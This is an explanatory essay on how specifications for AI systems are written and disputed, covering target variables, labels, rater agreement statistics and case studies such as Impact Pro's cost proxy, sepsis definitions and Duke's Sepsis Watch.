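# Who should write an AI system's specification when domain experts and developers disagree

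## What a model's specification contains and who takes part in writing it

An AI model's specification is everything that defines what the model should aim for: the quantity it predicts, the answers treated as correct, the penalty for each kind of error, the limits on its use, and any written rules or grading criteria. Domain experts and developers write it, mostly before training begins, and they often disagree about it. Domain experts work in the field where the model will be used, and include nurses, content moderation policy writers and fair-lending specialists. Developers are the people and the company that build and train the model. The two groups have clashed over hospital warning systems, social media feeds, credit scoring and, more recently, general-purpose chatbots.

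### A hospital alert, piece by piece

Suppose a hospital wants software that warns nurses when a patient on an ordinary ward is about to get seriously worse. No database records this, so the team must first choose a target variable, the measurable quantity that the model will predict. It picks "transfer to intensive care within 24 hours", which the hospital records reliably. This is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. It misses patients who deteriorate when intensive care has no free bed, and it includes patients whose surgeons had always planned to move them there.

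The next part of the specification is the labels, which are the recorded answers for each training example, here a yes or a no for each past patient. The transfer log supplies most of them, but somebody has to decide how to label awkward cases, such as a planned transfer or a patient who refused intensive care and died on the ward. *Machine Learning* (2025) defines training for this type of problem as finding the function that best captures the relationship between the inputs (pulse, blood pressure, blood tests) and the labels. The model has no other source for the correct answers, so it will reproduce any mistake in the labelling rule.

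The loss function, a formula that scores the model's errors during training, defines what "best" means. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the model gave a 10% chance to a transfer that then took place, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At 80%, the loss is about 0.22. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. A team that considers missed patients worse than false alarms can multiply the loss on them by, say, five.

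The trained model produces a probability, and the threshold is the probability above which a prediction leads to action. If the team sets the threshold at 15%, the system pages a nurse about every patient who scores higher. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also causes more false alarms, so the right level depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

An engineer can thus account for the harm of different errors either in the loss function used to train the model or in a later step that turns its output into advice. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to estimate the probability of pneumonia from an X-ray, with a separate step that turns the probability into advice. It argues that including the harm of errors in the loss function can backfire, because the loss affects what the model learns from the images as well as how it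 classifies them. A doctor who asks for "more weight on missed cases" may not know whether the engineer will change the loss function or the later step.

The last part sets limits on use. The team restricts the alert to adults because its records contain few children, and it forbids staff from using a low score as a reason to send a patient home.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use "specification" more narrowly, mainly for the loss function and similar components, but they usefully distinguish three kinds. The ideal specification is what the designers want, such as a warning in time to help. The design specification is what they build in, such as transfers within 24 hours. The revealed specification is how the system behaves in use, where the pager may sound mostly for patients whom doctors have already decided to move. Rudner and Toner's real example is a résumé-screening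 tool at Amazon. Engineers trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired, and it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Doctors and nurses tend to argue from the ideal specification, or from the revealed one after the system has performed badly for a few nights, while developers write the design specification.

### The counterparts in a chatbot

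No single target variable covers everything people ask of a general-purpose chatbot. In the first stage of training, the target is the next word in a text, which Rudner and Toner describe as a powerful but far from perfect proxy for a sensible response. For later training and for testing, developers need some other statement of what a good answer is, and two kinds of document provide it.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a grader uses to score an answer. The criteria serve as labels, and the weights set how much each error counts. In an invented example, a user writes that her father has chest pain and asks whether to wait until morning. The rubric gives 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance now, 4 for saying what to do until it comes, and minus 6 for suggesting a home remedy. An answer that urges her to call the ambulance but also recommends ginger tea gets 4 of the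 14 possible points.

The grader is often another model. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared model judges with clinicians who scored chatbot conversations on a rubric. Each judge's scores were consistent over five runs, with agreement of 0.92 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a very consistent grader can still apply a different standard from the experts. When GPT-4o and the clinicians disagreed, the most common pattern was a clinician rating of "Best Practice" and a GPT-4o rating of "High Potential for Harm".

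A behaviour document is a developer's written statement of how its general-purpose model should act. The best-known is OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists its main contents:

- hard rules, which neither users nor businesses building on the model can override
- defaults, for example on tone or objectivity, which they can change
- considerations to weigh in grey areas, such as preferring actions that someone can reverse
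- short examples of right and wrong answers. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company; the right answer supplies it, and the wrong one opens with the ethics.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did so because models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that others can change, and that most of the style rules are gone.

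A behaviour document is only part of a chatbot's specification. OpenAI leaves the training recipe and many internal policy distinctions out of its document, and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. A doctor who reads it learns what the company intends, but not which rubrics were used to grade the medical answers or who wrote those rubrics.

### Who takes part

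Five groups have a stake in these choices. Roughly, and with many exceptions, they bring the following:

| Party | What they typically know | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | How the work is really done, what the records leave out, which errors do harm | Their own patients, cases or files, under professional standards |
| Developers | What data exist, what a model can predict, what a change would cost | Whether the system works as described |
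| Managers | Budgets, deadlines, staff time | The decision to buy or launch |
| Regulators | The law, and failures at other organisations | Enforcing the rules for the public |
| People affected | What an error does to someone in their position | Usually nothing, though they live with the result |

The rows overlap in practice. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists working in healthcare and education. All of them had graduate training or at least a year's work experience in the relevant field.

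People can also take part in writing a specification without holding a decision right, which is the recognised power to settle a question rather than advise on it. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners, interviewed ten of them, and found that companies consult other parties mainly for commercial reasons such as customer value and compliance. Most respondents came from a paid online panel, so the survey is a rough guide to the industry. The paper also cites a review of 80 research articles about software built with outside participants. In most of those projects, the participants had no power over the core objectives.

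Experts' influence can shrink further when a project uses only a small part of what they know, for instance by treating field workers as data collectors. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024) calls this deskilling. Experts also have gaps in their own knowledge. In the fieldwork for *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), professionals helping to design criteria for a language model struggled with the task. They began to understand what a model judge does only after seeing sample scores with the judge's explanations.

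At OpenAI, anyone on the staff can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Outsiders can send feedback. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company writes the document and sets the boundaries, businesses direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A hospital that builds on the model can therefore decide much about its own chatbot, but it cannot change the boundaries OpenAI sets.

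### Four kinds of disagreement

People who argue about a specification may be arguing about quite different things. With the hospital alert:

- About facts: does a rising breathing rate give twelve hours' warning of a collapse, or only two?
- About how to measure something: everyone wants to catch deterioration, but is transfer to intensive care a fair sign of it?
- About values: how many false alarms a night is one earlier rescue worth?
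- About who has the decision right: does the chief nurse set the threshold, or does the company that sold the software?

More data can settle a question of fact and can help, up to a point, with a question of measurement. Data cannot determine how many false alarms are worth accepting for each rescue, or whether the nurse or the vendor gets to decide that. A single complaint often mixes several of these questions. "The threshold is too low" may mean that the alarm sounds more often than the vendor promised, or that the promised number of alarms was too high from the start.

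Experts and developers disagree especially often about measurement, because they judge a target variable by different criteria. Guerdan and colleagues found that the data scientists they studied weighed five: whether the variable captures the concept (validity), how well a model can predict it, how simple it is, whether it carries over to other sites, and how much it costs to collect. A clinician is likely to care most about validity. The data scientists often compromised on validity but not on predictive performance. One would not proceed with a project unless the model had at least a 0.7 chance of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, a standard measure on which guessing scores 0.5.

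### Measuring how far raters agree

Experts also disagree with one another, and when they supply the labels, developers want to know how much. Inter-rater reliability is how closely independent raters agree, usually corrected for chance agreement.

Suppose two nurses read the same 100 records and mark the patients they think were deteriorating. Each marks 10, and they agree on 80 of the 100 records.

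| | Nurse B flags | Nurse B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse A flags | 0 | 10 |
| Nurse A does not flag | 10 | 80 |

Agreement of 80% sounds respectable. But two people who each flagged a tenth of the records at random would both say yes 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say no 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement:

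κ = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These nurses did slightly worse than chance because, as the table shows, they never flagged the same patient.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinary eye specialists who judged whether 60 dogs were fit to breed, based on each dog's left eye. The specialists agreed on 88% of the dogs, but kappa was only 0.18 because both passed nearly every dog. When Kowalska and colleagues adjusted the figures so that passes and failures were about equal, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. It is therefore risky to compare kappas between studies in which a condition is rare and studies in which it is common.

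Statisticians disagree on the remedy. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) describe a case with 90% agreement and a kappa of −0.05. They treat the low kappa as a paradox and recommend a different statistic that stays close to the raw 90%. Kowalska and colleagues would keep kappa and report other figures beside it. Keeping kappa looks safer for a hospital alert. One of the alternative measures, twice the observed agreement minus one, gives the two nurses a reassuring 0.60. The raters in Shankar and Bangdiwala's case also never agreed on any member of the rare category, which is the category an alert exists to find.

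Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC) are two related measures that are often used. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can be used with several raters, missing answers and graded scales. The ICC suits numerical scores and is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or noise. *Digital physiotherapy assessment vs conventional face-to-face physiotherapy assessment* collects the conventional cut-offs, which put "substantial" agreement at a kappa above 0.60 and "acceptable" reliability at an alpha of 0.67. For the ICC, one authority sets the minimum at 0.70, and another calls anything below 0.40 poor. Kowalska and colleagues consider the cut-offs for kappa somewhat arbitrary.

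These numbers measure how much raters differ but don't explain why. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists scored chatbot answers with a shared rubric and reached ICCs of only 0.09 to 0.30. The paper attributes part of the disagreement to different tolerances for risk. This is a difference in values, but a reliability figure treats it as noise.

### How disputes end

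Sometimes the parties talk until they agree. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had to define diseases in pets from clinical notes. A vet picked out animals that the current rule misclassified, and the data scientist amended the rule. They repeated this 20 to 30 times, until the data scientist could accept that about a tenth of the labels would still be wrong.

Many disputes end in some other way:

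- Missing data. The expert's preferred measure does not exist, or costs too much to collect. A data scientist at a maths tutoring company wanted proper test scores, could get few of them, and did not want to take more lesson time for testing, so the team made do with data it already had.
- A manager's order, or the expectation of one. Another data scientist thought that a measure combining several outcomes captured student engagement better. Product managers and software engineers distrusted it when it contradicted their hopes for new features, and the simpler measure won.
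- An outside test. A university team or an auditor measures the running system and publishes a result that the developer has to answer.
- Law. A statute, a court or a regulator rules out one of the options, or requires one.
- Override in use. An override is a professional's decision to act against the model's output. If nurses silence most of the alarms, the threshold on paper stays at 15% while the ward works to another.
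- Abandonment. One team in the interviews had a model that predicted coeliac disease test results with good accuracy. Then a data scientist noticed that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, whereas the clinic meant to use the model on everyone who came through the door. The team looked for a way round the problem, found none, and dropped the project.

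## Choosing what the model should predict

To turn a goal such as "send car dealers better customers" or "help the sickest patients" into a target variable, somebody has to find a quantity already recorded for thousands of past cases. Facebook, for example, used engagement as a stand-in for what its users value, and a hospital that wants early warning of sepsis has to pick one of several rival definitions of the disease. Domain experts and developers may argue about which quantity comes closest to the goal, but they often settle on one because the company already has data on it.

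### Car loans: from a good lead to a score of 500

Passi and Barocas (2019) describe one such search in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. For six months in 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, which they call DataVector. Its subsidiary CarCorp sold car dealers "leads", the contact and employment details of people who wanted a car loan but had a poor credit score (between 300 and 600) or little credit history. Brian, a project manager at CarCorp (all the names are pseudonyms), wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

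CarCorp's business team first had to define a good lead. Some members thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock, but they all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. Ron, a business analyst, said they had narrowed the question to how likely a person was to buy or finance a car once CarCorp sent them to a given dealer. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so one might finance a person whom another had turned down. The target therefore became dealer-specific "financeability", or which dealer was most likely to finance a given person.

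To train a model on that target, the data scientists needed records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but dealers had little reason to tell it which ones they had approved, and few did. The data scientists said there was not enough data to match people with dealers and told the business team to invest in collecting more. The two teams also looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

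Credit scores looked promising because dealers rely on them heavily. Ron described two people with the same age, income and housing payment, one of whom gets a loan while the other does not, because their credit scores differ. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people had no reason to give that consent to a company that does not lend. For about a tenth of its leads, CarCorp had a rough range, such as 476–525, from business partners or firms that sold leads. The business analysts had found that these ranges helped them predict who would get a loan. They had struggled to predict the ranges with ordinary statistics and wondered if machine learning could do it for the other nine-tenths of leads.

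Alex, a data scientist, then found that the suppliers' score ranges could not serve as labels because they did not match. One supplier used 476–525 and 526–575, while another used 451–500 and 501–550. While Alex was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested simplifying the task by having the model sort people into only two classes, above 500 and below. According to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of getting a loan.

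That made the job easier, but many leads fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles the line, and there Alex's models did at best slightly better than chance. Another member of the data science team found free tax statistics by postal area, which did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but Alex could not tell whether it would help without buying it. The description on Experian's website did not convince Alex, and the team did not buy the data. The project stopped two months later.

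The dispute was about measurement, and missing data settled it at each stage. The business analysts, who knew the trade, proposed both the credit ranges and the cut-off at 500. The data scientists mostly ruled out what the data could not support, which gave them an informal veto. The substitute also changed how people thought about the goal. Ron explained the failure by saying how hard it is to tell one person with bad credit from another, since there are "a thousand reasons" for bad credit, and did not mention the difficulty of defining a good lead.

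The change of target could have greatly affected borrowers. If one local dealer would have financed a woman with a score of 480, CarCorp would have sent her details to that dealer under the matching plan, but under the 500 rule perhaps no dealer would have seen them. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, whereas the 500 rule might have led dealers to consider people they usually passed over. Choosing between the two is a question of values, which the teams never explicitly debated. Neither dealers nor borrowers took part in the discussions that Passi and Barocas describe. Passi and Barocas picked this project because its changes of target were especially visible, but they saw similar dynamics in several others.

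### Swapping targets

Guerdan and colleagues call CarCorp's move "swapping," which means replacing one outcome with another when the first fails on some criterion. It is one of five strategies they identified in interviews with data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Over about an hour, each data scientist described a past project and then chose a target for an imaginary one, such as predicting which patients would become seriously ill. They then reconsidered their choice after seeing charts of how well a model could predict each candidate target. The researchers recruited people from their own professional networks, so the interviews are better evidence of how swapping happens than of how common it is.

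One of the healthcare researchers wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with a heart condition. That was hard to predict, so the researcher switched to a measure of kidney function, which was strongly related to the test results already in the data. But some of those results were also closely related to how the kidney outcome was defined, so the model's success may have been partly circular. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a new prediction method, but would have worried more if doctors were going to use the model.

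The other strategies also involve making do:

- Borrowing from earlier work. A team that built an essay-scoring tool adopted the usual accuracy measure from the literature. The model that did best on it almost never awarded the top mark of six, and some students submitted 30 to 60 attempts in pursuit of one. The team changed the measure.
- Combining outcomes. One data scientist measured students' "academic work ethic" as the gap between their actual grades and the grades that their test scores predicted.
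- Using a cheap measure and checking it against a better one. The maths tutoring company that had few proper test scores estimated pupils' reading ability from an early lesson in its software, then compared the estimates with the scores it did have.
- Refining a definition case by case, as the vet and the data scientist did with pet diseases.

Several of these data scientists ended up with a target that was useful and defensible. But a team may lower its standards a little with each change. Guerdan and colleagues saw validity slip this way in several projects and call it "standard erosion". They suggest that teams agree on a minimum for each criterion before they start. They oppose the stricter rule of fixing the target before training any model, because data scientists often discover a target's faults only by working with the data.

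A minimum standard might have helped at CarCorp. If the teams had agreed at the start that the target must reflect a particular dealer's decision, the 500 rule would not have met that standard. The company would have had to choose between paying dealers for their records and giving up sooner.

### Fast software and the pull of a good score

Software can now train and test a model for each candidate target almost instantly, so a team can try dozens. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested whether people choose better targets when they can work this fast. They gave 48 students with some training in machine learning the data from a survey of college life during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants chose a target for a model that would find students whose mental health had suffered or, in another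 version of the task, whose academic performance had suffered. No survey question measured either of these directly. Participants could use any one of ten yes-or-no outcomes or join two with "or", which made 55 candidates. For each candidate they tried, the software showed the model's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it identified.

Each participant did two tasks, using two of the software's four versions. One version made no recommendations. The other three ranked the candidates by relevance to the goal, by sensitivity, or by both. The version that used both gave the most stars to candidates that no other candidate beat on both measures. A language model scored relevance by comparing each candidate's wording with the goal's.

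Participants who had no recommendations, or recommendations by sensitivity alone, chose targets that the model predicted better but that fitted the goal less well. The differences in relevance were more than one standard deviation. Those without recommendations tended to start with relevant candidates and drift towards ones with higher sensitivity, which Guo and colleagues call "performance bias". Participants do not seem to have noticed this, since with every version they rated their final choice "moderately relevant" on average. Those who could see relevance scores drifted less. Those who saw the combined ranking finished fastest, averaging 286 seconds against 402 with no recommendations, though the difference could be due to chance in a study this small.

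One weakness is that the researchers judged the final choices with the same relevance score that two versions of the software displayed. But they found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with a score based on the participants' own relevance judgments. It is less certain that the result applies to professionals. An experienced nurse may care much less than a student about a few extra points of sensitivity.

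The relevance score could also mislead people, because it compares words without accounting for causes. It would probably rate "health care costs" as close to "health care needs", and a widely used medical product was based on much the same assumption.

### Predicting cost in place of need

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The researchers had its inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict, along with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored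 at or above the 97th percentile, and referred others above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The developers wanted to predict who would need care, and chose total medical spending in the following year as the target. The model did not use race as an input. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

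The developers had trained the model to predict spending, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, jobs and childcare that leave no time for appointments, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. If hospitals spend less on one group than on another that is equally sick, an accurate forecast of spending will understate how sick the first group is.

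To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained new models in the same way on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for the cost model. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might object to that. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since the programmes are partly meant to save money, and note that it was standard across the industry. But they point out that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

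The paper also reports that removing the gap would raise the Black share of patients the hospital put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a separate simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The simulation measures the size of the gap, not the effect of switching to a new target.

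Doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients, so they could partly override the score, but they made little difference to the programme's racial makeup. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrolment rates, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band, the figure would have been 26.9%.

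The product was Impact Pro, which Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, sold to hospitals. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) quotes the company's reply that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The researchers' figures support this, but the researchers were asking whether cost was the right thing to predict. The company added that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care, which doctors and hospitals could address. According to the same report, the researchers reduced bias by 84% in one example when the algorithm considered more than future cost.

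New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day the paper was published. They asked the company to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that the departments called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". An outside test had made the company's choice of what to predict a legal matter, but the regulators did not tell the company what to predict instead.

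The paper has since become a standard example, and public bodies and researchers have taken up the problem more widely:

- In 2020 Congress asked the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care, as *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts.
- New York's financial services department later told insurers to test AI systems and outside data for unfair discrimination, and to look for a less biased alternative if they found a disproportionate effect on some group. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes the memo, which concerns decisions about whom to insure and at what price. Care programmes like the one at the hospital are a different matter.
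- *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a tool called AEquity on the same choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. It found that the tool could identify the least biased of the three from only 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available. A team could run such a check before building the full model, but somebody still has to think of the alternatives.

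### When treatment changes the outcome

Chronic conditions are a better target than cost, but a hospital's records contain only diagnosed conditions, and patients with poor access to care also get fewer tests. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that problems like this can remain even when every label is correct. Target specification bias is a mismatch between how decision makers define the target and how the labels represent it. It often arises because doctors want to know what would happen under some standard condition, such as equal treatment for everyone or no treatment, while the records show what happened after doctors treated each patient differently.

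Tal's main example is a project from 1995. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at highest risk. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors told the team the likely reason. Because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, doctors often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them.

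As an invented example, suppose a hospital treats 1,000 people with pneumonia, 100 of whom have asthma. On an ordinary ward, 20% of the asthma patients would die, compared with 10% of the others. The hospital sends everyone with asthma to intensive care, which cuts their risk of death to 5%, and treats everyone else on the ward.

| | Patients | Deaths in the records | Risk the model learns | Risk on an ordinary ward |
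|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 | 5 | 5% | 20% |
| No asthma | 900 | 90 | 10% | 10% |

The model predicts that asthma patients are half as likely to die as the other patients, but they would be twice as likely to die if treated on the same ward. If the hospital relies on this prediction and keeps the next 100 asthma patients on the ward, 20 of them would die instead of 5.

Testing the model on records not used in training, as developers usually do, would not reveal the problem. As long as the hospital keeps treating asthma patients in intensive care, about 5% of them will die, as the model predicts. The hospital cannot learn the 20% figure from even ten times as many such records, because no asthma patient in them stayed on the ward. Doctors could hardly withhold intensive care to find out, so the hospital would need evidence from elsewhere or an informed assumption.

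Tal distinguishes this from the problem with Impact Pro. Impact Pro's label was cost, which is a different kind of thing from illness, so a developer can improve the model by choosing a label that measures illness. In the pneumonia case, the label was already death, the outcome the doctors cared about, and the hospital had no reason to think it had miscounted deaths. But the doctors wanted to know who would die under equal care, and no hospital can record that for patients it treated unequally.

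Tal argues that a developer who says a model has done its job if it accurately finds patterns in real data is confusing the label with what the user wants to know. He compares the problem with atomic clocks. The official second is defined for a caesium atom free from all outside influence, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists therefore estimate how far each clock departs from the ideal, for instance by varying the density of the atoms and calculating how the clock would run at zero density. They include the remaining uncertainty when they state the clock's accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical models to make similar estimates and to report accuracy against the quantity that doctors care about.

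That is harder in a hospital than in a physics laboratory, because patients differ in many more ways than caesium atoms and much of what doctors do is never recorded. But developers can at least ask the people who do the work how their decisions affect the outcome. For the ward alert in the previous section, a nurse could explain that when she spots a patient getting worse and treats him in time, he never goes to intensive care. His outcome is then logged as a "no", and the model learns that patients like him are safe.

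## Deciding which patients count as having sepsis

Everyone in the pneumonia project agreed on which patients had died, but teams that build sepsis alerts have to work with a diagnosis that doctors disagree about. Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to an infection that can make a patient's organs fail, and it is the leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but no single test confirms the diagnosis. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) cites an exercise in which sepsis experts from across the United States reviewed patients' cases and often disagreed on the diagnosis.

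A developer needs every past patient labeled as having had sepsis or not. Clinicians at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina wrote their hospital's rule for assigning those labels, while hundreds of other hospitals used a rule from Epic Systems, the company that sells them their records software.

### Three definitions, three sets of patients

American institutions mainly use three definitions that a computer can apply to hospital records:

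- Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016, requires a suspected infection and worsening organs. In practice, an infection counts as suspected if a doctor ordered a culture (a sample in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria) and gave antibiotics. The organ part uses the SOFA score, which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, and requires a rise of at least two points. Most researchers and developers use this definition.
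- SEP-1 belongs to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that publishes how well hospitals treat sepsis. It looks for at least two general signs of inflammation, such as a fever or a fast pulse, along with a failing organ.
- The Adult Sepsis Event, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, requires a culture, a sustained course of antibiotics and a failing organ. Public health officials use it to track sepsis over time.

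Suppose a woman arrives with a fever, a fast pulse and failing kidneys. Her doctor orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics, but stops them two days later when the culture grows nothing and her kidneys recover. She has sepsis under Sepsis-3 and SEP-1, but not under the Adult Sepsis Event, which requires a longer course of antibiotics. A man with an infection and failing kidneys, but no fever, fast pulse or other sign of inflammation, would count under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1.

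Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied all three definitions to 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. Their version of SEP-1 differs somewhat from the official measure because a computer had to be able to apply it to the records.

| Definition | Visits that count as sepsis | Of these, patients who left the emergency department without admission | Median time from arrival to onset |
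|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 374 | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 44 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 6 | 1.7 hours |

A model trained on the Adult Sepsis Event would learn that patients well enough to leave the emergency department almost never have sepsis. One trained on Sepsis-3 would flag more people, including some whose suspected infection turns out to be something else. One trained on SEP-1 would probably give more weight to temperature and pulse, and it would suit a hospital that wants to do well on the federal measure.

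Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event also depend on what doctors did. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out that Sepsis-3 leaves out anyone who never received cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis every doctor missed is therefore labeled as not having it. An alert can also make a patient more likely to be labeled as having sepsis, because a doctor who sees it may order a culture and antibiotics to be safe, which meets half of the definition.

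### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke had already tried an automatic warning for patients who were getting worse. For some high-risk patients, a pop-up appeared in the records over 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. This is alert fatigue, in which people who see mostly false alarms start to ignore all alarms. The warning did not improve patients' outcomes.

In October 2015 a group of front-line clinicians proposed a project to detect sepsis earlier, and hospital leaders launched it the following April. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team built the system, called Sepsis Watch. People who worked on the system wrote both main papers about it, and the papers record few open arguments.

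The clinicians soon changed the project's aim because they thought most treatment failures happened when staff did not follow up, rather than when doctors missed the sepsis. SEP-1 calls for dozens of steps in the first six hours, and patients at Duke often received some of them but missed the ones due at three and six hours. One physician urged the team to "think beyond detection". Most of the finished software therefore tracks whether staff have completed each step of treatment. If the developers had worked from the original proposal alone, they could have spent two years improving the predictions without addressing the larger problem of follow-up.

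The team labeled patients as having sepsis using criteria in line with SEP-1, the federal sepsis measure. The hospital was doing badly on that measure and wanted to improve, so the regulator's definition was the natural starting point. A group of clinicians from several disciplines decided the details, such as how far back to look for each test result and which values to treat as abnormal, but they did not have to settle what sepsis is.

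The choice of time windows and cut-offs may have greatly affected how many patients counted as having sepsis. Under Duke's criteria, 6.5% of adult visits to its emergency department between March and August 2018 involved sepsis. In the data that Dutta and colleagues analysed, the share was between 1.1% and 2.6%, depending on the definition. The hospitals treat different patients, but a gap that wide probably also reflects these choices.

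Clinicians also specified and reviewed every data element the model used. They told the developers they cared most about the share of alerts that would be correct. They would accept a model whose reasoning nobody could follow, because doctors treat sepsis much the same way whatever its cause. The developers trained a neural network to estimate, every hour, the chance that a patient would meet the criteria within the next four hours. A separate program checked every five minutes for patients who already met them.

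Clinicians reviewed patients' charts in several rounds to choose the threshold and settled on a score of 60%. One alert in five was right at that threshold, so a score of 60% did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Sending everyone four false alarms for each real case could easily have brought back the old problem. The clinicians proposed sending the alerts to the hospital's rapid response nurses, who already helped with deteriorating patients on all the wards. The nurse on duty watched a tablet and telephoned the emergency physician about each flagged patient, and only the physician could diagnose sepsis or order treatment.

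For three months before the pilot began in November 2018, only four clinicians who had helped design the system could see its output. The team had set targets in advance and openly discussed switching the system off if it missed them. A governance committee, with leaders from emergency nursing, emergency medicine, hospital medicine, information technology and the innovation team, met monthly to decide on changes. After the first month, it heard feedback from the nurses and made a few changes to the workflow. The first version of the software let nurses "snooze" a patient, which took the patient off the screen for 12 hours, but the second version kept every patient visible.

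So Duke's clinicians had the authority to decide the aim, the label and the threshold, within a project that hospital leaders had approved and paid for. The disagreement about the aim was partly factual, and the hospital's records helped resolve it.

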